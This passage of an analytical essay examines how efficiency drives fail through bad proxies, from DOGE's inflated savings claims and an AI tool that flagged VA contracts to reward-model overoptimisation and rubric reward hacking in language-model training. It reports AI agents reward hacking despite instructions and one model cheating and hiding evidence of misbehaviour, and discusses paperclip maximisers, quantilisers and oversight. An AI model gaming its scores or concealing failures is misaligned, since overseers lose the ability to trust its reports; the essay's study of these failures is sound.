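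The reply is almost right, but it fails if efficiency is a ratio. As the earlier example of a cost ratio showed, a firm can improve its ratio by dropping a profitable service and still end up worse off. This can happen even with a perfect measure of value. For example, a childcare centre that lays off half its carers may give parents more value for each unit of cost, yet the value parents lose may be greater than the savings. So the reply works only if efficiency means getting the most out of all the resources people have, including whatever they save.

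With that change, efficiency can't be bad, but only because the definition rules it out. Nobody at a real childcare centre can calculate efficiency in this sense. A manager who has calculated something else, such as children per carer, can't defend her target by saying that true efficiency is always good. Armstrong's complaint is fair when supporters use the definition this way to protect a particular measure.

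The researcher Katja Grace takes a position between the two. She usually thought that critics of efficiency were confused. If a childcare centre crammed many children into one room, she would complain that its owners cared only about profit and staying within the law. She thought a centre that efficiently served her own values would be wonderful. But she came to suspect that efficiency deserved some of its bad reputation, because people who pursue it tend to leave things out. They don't know exactly what makes a childcare centre good, and they are even worse at putting it into numbers. Grace is unsure whether they do worse than people who never aim for efficiency, but she guesses that they usually don't and that people notice the exceptions.

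The earlier cases mostly support Grace. Researchers made the cost algorithm fairer by changing what it predicted, without giving up efficiency, so the fault was in its goal. Spare hospital beds are not wasteful either, once patients' waiting time is taken into account. But Soviet planners counted tonnes, health-care software predicted payments and technology companies ranked staff by tokens, largely because those quantities were easy to count. An efficiency drive needs a number, so its managers tend to favour goals that are easy to measure. Critics are therefore right to expect such drives to leave out what is hard to measure, although managers who ignore efficiency will make other mistakes, such as keeping a useless programme going.

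### Why the goal is hard to write down

Choosing a better goal helps only if someone can write the goal down, and its benefits are sometimes hard to measure. In *Musk is doing a number on efficiency*, the management scholar Henry Mintzberg (2025) says that when people hear a restaurant is efficient, most think of fast service and few think of the food. He concludes that efficiency in practice means measurable efficiency. Since costs are usually easier to measure than benefits, managers cut measurable costs at the expense of benefits that are harder to measure, such as what a child learns in a classroom. Economic costs are also easier to measure than social ones, so a factory can look efficient while it pollutes the air.

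Mintzberg gives examples and no data, but his account fits the savings at Stafford Hospital, where the board could track its finances much more easily than its patients' comfort. Managers can sometimes assess a benefit without measuring it by asking people who see the work, and they can treat a saving as provisional until they have done so.

Even perfect measurement would not settle what a childcare centre should maximise if parents want different things. Suppose three parents each rank three uses for some spare money.

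| Parent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lower fees | Longer hours | Smaller groups |
| Ben | Longer hours | Smaller groups | Lower fees |
| Chloe | Smaller groups | Lower fees | Longer hours |

Two of the three parents prefer lower fees to longer hours, two prefer longer hours to smaller groups, and two prefer smaller groups to lower fees. Whatever the centre chooses, a majority would prefer something else. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options, including majority voting, can always give a consistent order and also meet a few modest conditions of fairness. The centre could ask how strongly each parent feels, but someone would still have to decide whether Ana's need for lower fees matters as much as Ben's need for longer hours. Similarly, Kantorovich's method could find the best plan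 only after someone had decided what each product was worth.

Armstrong concludes from such disagreements that if a society pursued one measure very efficiently, groups would fight hard to control that measure. Where institutions change slowly, losing a vote harms people less, so they find it easier to compromise. This is a good reason to limit how much depends on a single formula, though slow institutions also protect bad arrangements.

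People also change their minds about what they want. Armstrong's example is honour, which once mattered a great deal but became less important as police, contract law and regulation gave people other reasons to trust one another. Nobody could have learned this by maximising honour more efficiently. An organisation can replace its measure, but people need some standard other than the old measure to judge whether the new one is better.

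A metric can also change what people want without teaching them anything. An article that DT Next republished from The Conversation applies the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's book *The Score* to companies' token leaderboards. Nguyen argues that metrics are convenient because they put different things on one scale, but that they do this by ignoring what makes each thing distinctive. What people measure then shapes their goals. One engineer might run tasks she knows are pointless to climb a leaderboard, while another might come to believe that using tokens is what good engineers do. The second engineer isn't gaming the metric, because for her it has replaced the value it stood for, and she might sincerely tell her manager that the leaderboard works well.

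From the outside, her change of mind could look just like learning. One rough check is whether people still want the higher number once nobody rewards or displays it. Nguyen describes a real possibility, but the article gives no evidence of how often it happens.

Some activities are worth doing for their own sake, so the time they take isn't simply a cost. Armstrong imagines writing a program that makes perfect moves in a game, which would guarantee victory and ruin the fun. As Grace remarks, nobody hopes to give their children an efficient childhood. If each hour of an activity is a cost *c*, its value is

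result − *c* × hours,

and finishing sooner is better. If people enjoy the hours, the minus sign becomes a plus, and finishing sooner is worse. An hour can also be both. When a nurse talks with a patient, the hospital pays her wages and the patient gets company. A manager could add the patient's enjoyment to the formula, but a nurse who has to record and justify each conversation may turn it into another task. It may be better to set no target for such work.

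### How DOGE counted savings

In January 2025 President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut federal spending. Elon Musk oversaw it until late May that year, and it closed on 4 July 2026. According to The Daily Beast's *Musk Suffers Fresh DOGE Humiliation in Bombshell Report* (2026), Musk originally hoped to save $2 trillion, and DOGE's last update, in January 2026, claimed $215 billion. Savings cover only the cost side of efficiency, so DOGE would record the same saving for cancelling a useless contract as for a vital one of the same size.

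DOGE listed individual cuts on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. It said it calculated the saving on a contract as the total value minus the amount the government had already obligated, or legally committed (Military Times, *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion*, 2026). The total value can include work that the government would never have ordered.

Suppose a contract allows an agency to spend up to 100, and the agency has obligated 10 and would probably spend another 30. If the agency cancels the contract, DOGE claims a saving of 90. But the agency avoids spending only 30, and it pays 2 to settle with the contractor and 15 to have the most urgent work done elsewhere, so it saves 13. If the public also loses services worth 20, the cancellation does more harm than good.

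The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the page in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026). By July 2026 the page listed $110 billion in claimed savings on contracts, grants and leases, but GAO found that some of the estimates were wrong or lacked evidence. DOGE had not followed its own method for most of the contract savings. GAO could not verify the method behind 96% of the grant savings. Of the 264 leases on the page, 108 were already on their way to termination when DOGE began.

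The page also listed about $1.76 billion in savings from ending a contract that provides computer services to more than 700 military medical facilities. DOGE had agreed to leave the contract alone after discussing it with defence officials, but never removed the claim. In total, the page listed 13,476 contracts as terminated, with savings of more than $61 billion. According to Military Times, GAO found no record of termination for 2,503 of them, which accounted for $27.4 billion, or about 45% of the claimed savings. Agencies may have cut some of those contracts in other ways, such as by reducing their value.

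Reporters had found similar problems earlier. CBS News' *DOGE's "wall of receipts" riddled with inaccuracies and unsubstantiated claims* (2026) cites the broadcaster's own review of three of the largest cuts that DOGE had claimed by August 2025. The real savings were less than 3% of the amount claimed.

Replacement costs were large at the Department of Homeland Security, which worked with DOGE to cancel all or part of nearly 440 contracts in 2025. The department expected to avoid about $10.5 billion in costs, mostly on information technology contracts that ran until 2034. But it still needed the technology, and it spent $1.7 billion that year on other contracts to meet the same needs, according to FedScoop's *DOGE, DHS axed IT contracts to save money* (2026). At that rate, the replacements would cost more than the claimed saving in just over six years. GAO says only that the actual saving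 will be smaller than the department reported.

### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and pays benefits for former members of the armed forces. In March 2025 it began cancelling 585 contracts that it considered duplicative or inessential (Edwards, 2025, *VA to Phase Out $1.8B in Non-Mission-Critical, Duplicative Contracts*). It then sent Congress two quite different lists, which its inspector general later checked. *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Military Times, 2026) describes the results.

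| Source | Contracts | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| VA announcement, March 2025 | 585 | $1.8 billion |
| VA list for Congress, May 2025 | 446 | $120.9 billion |
| VA list for Congress, July 2025 | 1,664 | $1.4 billion |
| Inspector general, September 2026 | 435 | $1.1 billion |

The May list valued one contract, worth about $74 million, at more than $21 billion. A contracting official told investigators that a departmental dashboard had miscalculated the values. The July list included hundreds of contracts that the VA had never terminated, some of them for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps.

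The $1.1 billion is what the 435 contracts were worth over their whole term, including money the VA had already paid, so even that figure is not a saving. The VA had also terminated and then reinstated another 100 contracts, which means it reversed nearly one in five of its terminations. One reinstated contract paid for checks on invoices from companies that perform disability examinations. Cancelling it would count as a saving, although the checks could have saved money by catching overcharging.

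The department's staff had little time to find such cases. On 21 February 2025 their leaders told them to review 1,049 contracts in under 11 hours, though many offices shared the work. Four days later, senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations before some offices had finished their reviews. The list of contracts to terminate shrank as the reviews continued.

### An AI tool for finding waste

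The AI tool that later became well known played no part in those February orders. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, joined DOGE on 17 March and had a first version working the next day. It used a language model to label contracts "munchable", meaning the VA could do without them. It flagged more than 2,000, according to ProPublica, which obtained the code.

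Lavingia told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but gave it little information about how the VA works or which services its hospitals depend on. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document. It flagged internet service for VA offices because internet access was several steps removed from treating patients. It also flagged a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model had found no details of the lift contract and treated that as a reason to cancel it.

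The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or roughly $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were in public databases. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected these errors, and nothing published links them to the $120.9 billion that the VA reported in May.

Lavingia revised the instructions after seeing earlier results. ProPublica found that every clarification prompted by a past error dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that the tool was not aggressive enough. If programmers correct only missed contracts, the list of flagged contracts will keep growing, whether or not it gets more accurate.

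The instructions also told the model to flag contracts for cancellation if VA employees could do the work themselves, and it flagged more than 500 for that reason. But the VA had a hiring freeze, and officials aimed to cut about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 staff. Lavingia acknowledged that outside companies might do some of this work better.

After Lavingia published the code, some contractors asked him how to keep their contracts. If the VA had kept using the tool, they could have written "direct patient care" on the first page of their next contract, and the list would have favoured companies that knew how the tool worked.

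### The officials' defence and the evidence so far

VA officials called the AI review a "commonsense precedent" and said employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed contracts several times before ending them. Lavingia agreed that people made the final decisions, and said he would never recommend simply doing what his code suggested. But he put the flagged contracts at the top of the list he handed over. As with the forecasts of nursing stays, software can influence decisions that people make by directing their attention.

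ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The tool may not have caused the cancellations, since officials had other lists and other reasons to cut.

After the inspector general's report, a VA spokesman told Military Times that the department had ended wasteful contracts and saved more than $1 billion without harming veterans' care. The report supports part of this defence, finding that about 86% of the terminated contracts were for consulting and that contracting officials generally followed federal purchasing rules. But the inspector general did not calculate savings, so the report's $1.1 billion figure can't confirm the VA's claim about savings. The published findings also don't establish whether veterans' care was harmed.

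DOGE did not answer GAO's questions. GAO found potential savings in some of the contracts it examined, but the audits published by early October 2026 give no reliable total for what the government saved after settlements and replacements, or for what people lost. GAO plans further reports on grants and job cuts at Homeland Security.

GAO's auditors also look for ways to make government more efficient. In May 2026 they listed changes that could save the government between $132 billion and $251 billion, according to FedScoop's *GAO IDs up to $251 billion in cost savings across agencies* (2026). One was for the VA and the defence department to review their agreements for sharing health-care resources, which might save tens of millions of dollars a year. These are estimates too, but in this example the agencies would start from the care they need to provide and look for a cheaper way to do so.

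GAO's only recommendation for the Wall of Receipts was that the page prominently disclose the known problems with its data. Disclosure would help readers judge the claimed savings, but they would still need other evidence to decide whether a cancelled service had been worth its cost.

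## What the failures imply for delegating optimisation to AI

The VA could reverse some of its contract terminations because people still made the final decisions. An organisation that lets an AI system choose the cuts and carry them out loses much of that protection. But an AI system differs from a Soviet factory director in ways that might help, so we can't assume that AI will repeat the failures of human institutions.

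### Why AI might make the failures worse

An AI system can search through far more options than a person can, so it finds more of the options that a proxy overrates. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains this with an auction. Several bidders guess the value of an item worth $10. Their guesses are right on average, but the winner is usually someone who guessed too high.

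The same thing happens to an agent that estimates the value of many actions and picks the highest. Suppose five actions are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them are typically off by $2. Five others lose $20 each, and its estimates of those are typically off by $100. The agent will pick one of the losing actions about nine times in ten, even though its estimates are unbiased. More options make this worse. If errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of five errors averages about 1.2 standard deviations above zero, the largest of a thousand about 3.2, and the largest of a million about 4.9.

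An AI agent's speed matters because people are slow to notice bad targets. An agent that changes a company's prices a thousand times a day will make about 30,000 changes between the managers' monthly reviews.

Automation can also remove the people who would have made exceptions to a bad rule, such as a doctor who lets a frail patient stay for a fifth hour. Human discretion is an uneven protection, though, since it also allowed officials in Ryazan to sign false receipts.

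Armstrong began his case for inefficiency with a more extreme example, a superintelligent AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole universe into them. Asking for a fixed number would not help, because the AI would go on making spare paperclips, machines to count them, and defences, each of which slightly raises the chance that it has met its target. Armstrong blamed the AI's always choosing the maximum, and wrote that the world would be much safer if an AI accepted even a little inefficiency.

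That last claim is weak. An AI that settled for 99% of the possible paperclips would leave people hardly better off. Maximising is harmless if the formula includes everything people care about, so the danger comes from combining a powerful search with an incomplete goal. Armstrong's AI can find the best of all possible actions, whereas existing systems search only a small part of them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more careful version of the argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study agents that people judge only by outcomes, using a fixed formula, and compare two baselines. A robot that knows nothing about the world or about people's wishes will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit it, which would be far worse. Marklund and colleagues call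 a result catastrophic if it is worse than a chosen level between these baselines.

They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent will produce a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable. They assume that the agent understands its environment and finds the highest-scoring policy, and that nobody changes the formula while it runs. The result is therefore a reason to be careful about giving a very powerful system a fixed goal, but it is less relevant to an agent whose users revise its instructions every day.

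### What happens when training goes too far

Experiments on language models show a milder form of the same problem. Developers want models to give answers that people like, but human opinions are expensive to collect. So developers ask people to compare a limited number of answers, and use the results to train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores more highly.

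In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as developers push that score higher. To avoid paying human judges, they used a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised against each proxy using reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself, and best-of-*n*, which has the model write *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

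At first the true score rose along with the proxy score. Later it fell while the proxy score continued to rise. With best-of-*n*, the true score closely followed

true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original behaviour. The number *α* sets the early gains, and *β* sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into them. The true score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a *d* of about 2.4, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 3.2. The researchers fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well.

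Larger proxies trained on more comparisons held up better. The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) reached its peak at almost the same *d* as one with 1.2 billion, although we might expect a more capable model to exploit the proxy sooner. Gao and colleagues tested only those two sizes. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the pattern might not hold for models that could.

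The experiment used very old models from the GPT-3 family, but *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall with a newer training method. In this method, developers write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to each question, and an AI judge decides which criteria each answer meets. Yang and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a cheap judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

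A better judge helps a great deal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) looked at the criteria that the training judge credited a model with newly meeting, and measured the share that a panel of three leading AI models unanimously judged unmet. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

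Even the strong judge could not make up for an incomplete rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges who assessed the answers as a whole preferred the ones the model gave before training. The trained model's answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, relevant and concise. Hospitals had much the same problem when they met their waiting-time targets by letting care that nobody measured get worse.

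The decline is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a proxy overstates the quality of every answer by the same amount. The proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. The damage depends on whether the search favours the answers that the proxy overrates most.

How far developers can safely go also depends on how much they know about what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly in line with

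√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the square of Gao and colleagues' distance *d*. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. Collecting more comparisons raises this limit only slowly. Going from a thousand to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, though these also used an AI model in place of human judges.

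Developers can instead collect fresh comparisons during training and update the proxy. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, each with a new proxy, adds *βd* log *k* to the true score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows the decline but helps less each time.

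### Why AI might avoid some of the failures

Unlike Armstrong's paperclip maker, which understands only its formula, today's language models have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and can usually identify the purpose of a request. If a hospital manager asks one for a plan to get patients out of the emergency department within four hours, it will probably recognise that leaving them in ambulances outside defeats the purpose.

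AI systems also need not share a manager's self-interest. The manager of the steel mill understated his labour to get an easy year. An AI scheduler has no job to lose and no bonus to earn, so it might report the true figure, and planners would then avoid the false data that worried Shalizi. But the company that owns the scheduler has interests too, and the scheduler can serve them without having a selfish motive itself.

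Many of the failures did not depend on self-interest. The cost algorithm passed over sicker patients although it had nothing to gain. Arbital argues that a powerful AI would likewise find the gaps in its instructions without any ill will, just by searching for very high scores.

The best reason for optimism is that people can inspect and retest AI systems. METR gave agents the same task with five different wordings and compared the results, whereas nobody can rerun the Ryazan meat campaign with a different pledge. Developers can also look for warning signs inside a model. Mahmoud and colleagues had their model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. When training is going well, the two likelihoods move closer together. In all four training runs, this measure closely tracked the panel's scores and peaked within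 100 steps of them. The weak judge's scores did not show when to stop. If the method works on other tasks, developers could use it to stop training in time without expensive judges.

### Knowing what people want and doing it

A model can understand a request and still not carry it out as intended, just as a student can know that an essay should be her own work and copy it anyway. Training makes higher-scoring responses more likely, so if a shortcut scores higher than honest work, training reinforces the shortcut, even if the model could explain why its user would object.

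The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In METR's 2025 test, most attempts involved reward hacking even when agents were told not to cheat, so misunderstanding can't have been the main cause. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model, also cheated and tried to hide evidence of misbehaviour. An AI system can therefore try to hide its failures even though it has no career to protect.

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found very few shortcuts after improving the tests, and Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the models held back out of respect for the user's intention. Better tests leave less to exploit, and a stronger model may need fewer shortcuts.

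Some failures of human institutions are more likely than others to recur when optimisation is delegated to AI. False reporting to protect a career may become rarer. Failures caused by leaving something important out of the goal should carry over almost unchanged, and a faster, wider search could make them worse. A model's understanding of what people want will reduce these failures only if its developers also train it to act on that understanding, which they have only partly managed so far.

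### Stopping at good enough

Armstrong's remedy was an AI that accepts any option that is good enough instead of always seeking the maximum. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. The four-hour target worked partly in this way.

Satisficing limits the pressure to improve a score but doesn't determine which acceptable option an agent will choose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) points out that one way to reach a modest goal is to build a second AI that maximises it. A limit can also become a target. Manheim gives the example that when rules limited crews' working hours, airlines scheduled crews as close to the limit as they could.

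The MIRI article summarises a more precise proposal by the researcher Jessica Taylor, called a quantiliser. The designer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human worker might take, and ranks them by score. The quantiliser then picks at random from the top fraction *q*. Each action in that top fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and all the others drop out. If harm can't be negative, it follows that

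expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × the ordinary expected harm.

With *q* = 0.1 and an ordinary expected harm of 0.01, the expected harm is at most 0.1, and it reaches that level only if all the harmful actions are among the top tenth. A maximiser has no such guarantee, because it always chooses the action with the highest score, even if that action is a disaster. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same guarantee does better on the score.

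The guarantee weakens as the designer asks for better plans. If harm here means the probability of a disaster, the limit on that probability at *q* = 0.01 is 1, which rules out nothing. A designer who wants a plan that only one worker in a million would think of needs a much smaller *q*. The risk also adds up over repeated choices. An agent that makes 100 such choices a day at *q* = 0.1 could cause ten times as much expected harm each day as a person making the same number. MIRI notes that quantilisers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions like these.

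A quantiliser's safety also depends on the ordinary actions it imitates being mostly safe. Suppose a designer builds one from the behaviour of Soviet managers and ranks them by reported output. If 5% of the managers invent large amounts of output, they will probably all be in the top tenth, and a quantiliser that picks at random from that tenth will imitate a fraudulent manager half the time.

Developers already use a similar method called best-of-*n*, which samples *n* answers and keeps the one that scores highest on the proxy. No answer becomes more than *n* times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so best-of-ten carries the same guarantee as a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1. Keeping *n* small limits the harm even when nobody knows what is wrong with the proxy.

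### Leaving the goal open

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have developed a different idea, which is to make the AI system uncertain about its goal so that it has a reason to ask. Suppose people are equally likely to gain 10 or lose 8 from an action, and the system can't tell which. If it goes ahead, the average gain is 1. If it first asks someone who knows, she allows the good action and stops the bad one. The average gain is then 5, so the system does better by letting her switch it off.

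This reason weakens if she makes mistakes. If she judges correctly only 55% of the time, asking her is worth 0.95, and the system does slightly better by acting alone. The reason disappears once the system is sure the action is good.

Arbital argues that this certainty may be a mistake. Designers have to tell the system what it is uncertain about, for example by defining people's values as whatever their brains most strongly want. While the system knows little about brains, it learns from people's objections. Once it knows everything about them, it might conclude that it should give everyone heroin, and it would learn nothing new from a person shouting "stop". Designers could build in permanent uncertainty, but a system cautious enough to be safe might never act. Keeping an AI uncertain is therefore useful while it is still learning and people can judge its plans, but it can't replace a good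 definition of the goal.

Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to an incomplete contract. No employment contract lists everything a worker should or shouldn't do. Courts, professional standards and ordinary decency fill the gaps, which is why the Texarkana contractors caused a scandal even though they kept to the letter of theirs. Nothing similar supplies the terms missing from an objective function. The comparison suggests that designers should spend less effort trying to write a complete objective and more building the equivalent of courts and customs, such as rules for when an agent must stop and ask. It leaves open how to make an agent follow those rules when breaking them would raise its score.

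### Measures that are harder to game

Manheim suggests several ways of making a measure harder to game. Managers can combine different measures, keep some of them secret, choose their weights at random, or decide after the work is done which ones will count. They can also add people's judgement, such as ratings by colleagues. Each method has a drawback. Staff guess secret measures by seeing who gets rewarded, combined measures leave them unsure what to aim for, and they may think a random or late choice is unfair.

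Some of these difficulties are smaller with AI. Developers don't have to persuade a language model that a random test is fair, and they can write as many secret tests as their resources allow. But every score an agent receives from a secret test reveals a little about the test's contents, so developers need to replace the tests or limit how often they report the results.

Yang and colleagues tested dropping a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so the model could not rely on the same trick earning points every time. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. The method slowed the decline on science questions, but the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

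Randomly dropping criteria works less well when several of them reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout, and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which improved the stronger judge's scores further.

*STAR-GRPO* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on a rubric score, but reduces the score's influence when a second AI judge, which doesn't see the rubric, disagrees with it. Switching from ordinary training to this method lowered the rubric score from 0.564 to 0.549 but raised an independent judge's score from 0.271 to 0.317. A developer who watched only the rubric score would have rejected the better method. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead describes a way to repair faults in the rubric before training starts, which developers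 could combine with either of the other methods.

These gains are modest, and the AI judges that measured them can make the same mistakes as each other. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the two made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. For example, both often gave full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Two judges that each miss 10% of faults would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same faults.

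### Conditions for delegating a task

None of these remedies is reliable enough to make every task safe to delegate, so an organisation has to consider the task as well as the system. The most important condition is that people can check the results at a reasonable cost. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) sort work by what it costs to automate and to check. Work that is cheap to automate and affordable to check is safe to delegate. They worry about work that AI does cheaply but people can't afford to check, and they expect such work to grow because computing keeps getting cheaper while human attention does not. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits the company that tried to double its pull requests, where people reviewed a shrinking share of the changes.

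Catalini and colleagues also explain why companies may delegate such work anyway. Suppose an agent saves 100 on each task but causes a loss of 10,000 in 2% of cases, or 200 per task on average. Checking costs 50 per task and catches 90% of the failures. Counting the effects on both the company and its customers, each task loses 100 on average without checks and gains 30 with them. But if the company bears only a quarter of the losses and its customers bear the rest, the company gains 50 per task without checks and only 45 with them. It will skip the checks unless the law or its customers make it pay for more of the harm.

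Checking is of little use if the damage is already done, so it also matters whether people can reverse a mistake. A company can restore an old version of a program in minutes, but a hospital can't restore the sight a patient lost because it cancelled her appointment. Slack gives people time to notice a problem and fix it. A hospital with empty beds can cope with a faulty admissions forecast for a day, while one at 95% occupancy may have patients in corridors within hours.

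An independent audit guards against errors in the measure itself. The auditor should use evidence other than the agent's score, and her pay should not depend on that score. A second model is a poor substitute for a person who checks a random sample of the work by hand, because AI judges can miss the same errors.

Finally, someone needs to have the authority to change the goal and be willing to use it. Party investigators in the Soviet Union found many false reports but could not abolish output targets. The person who changes an agent's goal will often have to accept a lower score, as would a developer who chose the better method in *STAR-GRPO*. Her managers should therefore not judge her by that score.

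### An easy task and a hard one

Suppose a shop asks an AI agent to speed up the program that produces its monthly sales report. The staff can compare the new program's reports with the old ones for the past five years, including months the agent never saw. They can also run both programs side by side and go back to the old one if the results differ. If the report isn't due until the afternoon, a failed run in the morning does little harm. An accountant who gains nothing from a faster program can trace a few sales by hand, and the manager who ordered the work can tell the agent that memory use matters too. Some rare cases may still cause trouble, such as a refund for a product the shop no longer sells, but the shop can delegate this task with little risk even if it doesn't fully trust the agent.

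Marklund and colleagues describe a much harder case, in which an agent maintains the software that runs an electricity grid. The utility company scores the agent on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes periodic simulations.

The staff can't easily check the results, because the failures that matter most are rare. If the grid runs for 24 months without a major blackout, the true rate could still be as high as one every eight months, at the usual 95% confidence limit. Simulations help, but they cover only the emergencies that engineers thought of, and the agent could learn to write code that passes them. A blackout can spread before anyone can restore the old software, and restoring it afterwards doesn't undo the harm. If the company also rewards low costs, the agent has a reason to cut the spare generating capacity that would have contained a blackout.

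An independent audit would need engineers with their own simulator and enough time to read the agent's changes. Such engineers may become harder to find. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to automate junior work first, and junior work is how people learn to check these systems. Someone at the company would have the formal authority to change the agent's goal, but after two years without a blackout she would find it hard to justify higher costs to prevent one.

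The company could still delegate parts of this work. It could have the agent forecast electricity demand, compare the forecasts with actual demand for a full winter, and leave decisions about spare capacity to its engineers. It would save less money than if it let the agent run the whole grid, but a bad forecast would only waste some fuel, and the company would see the error the next day.
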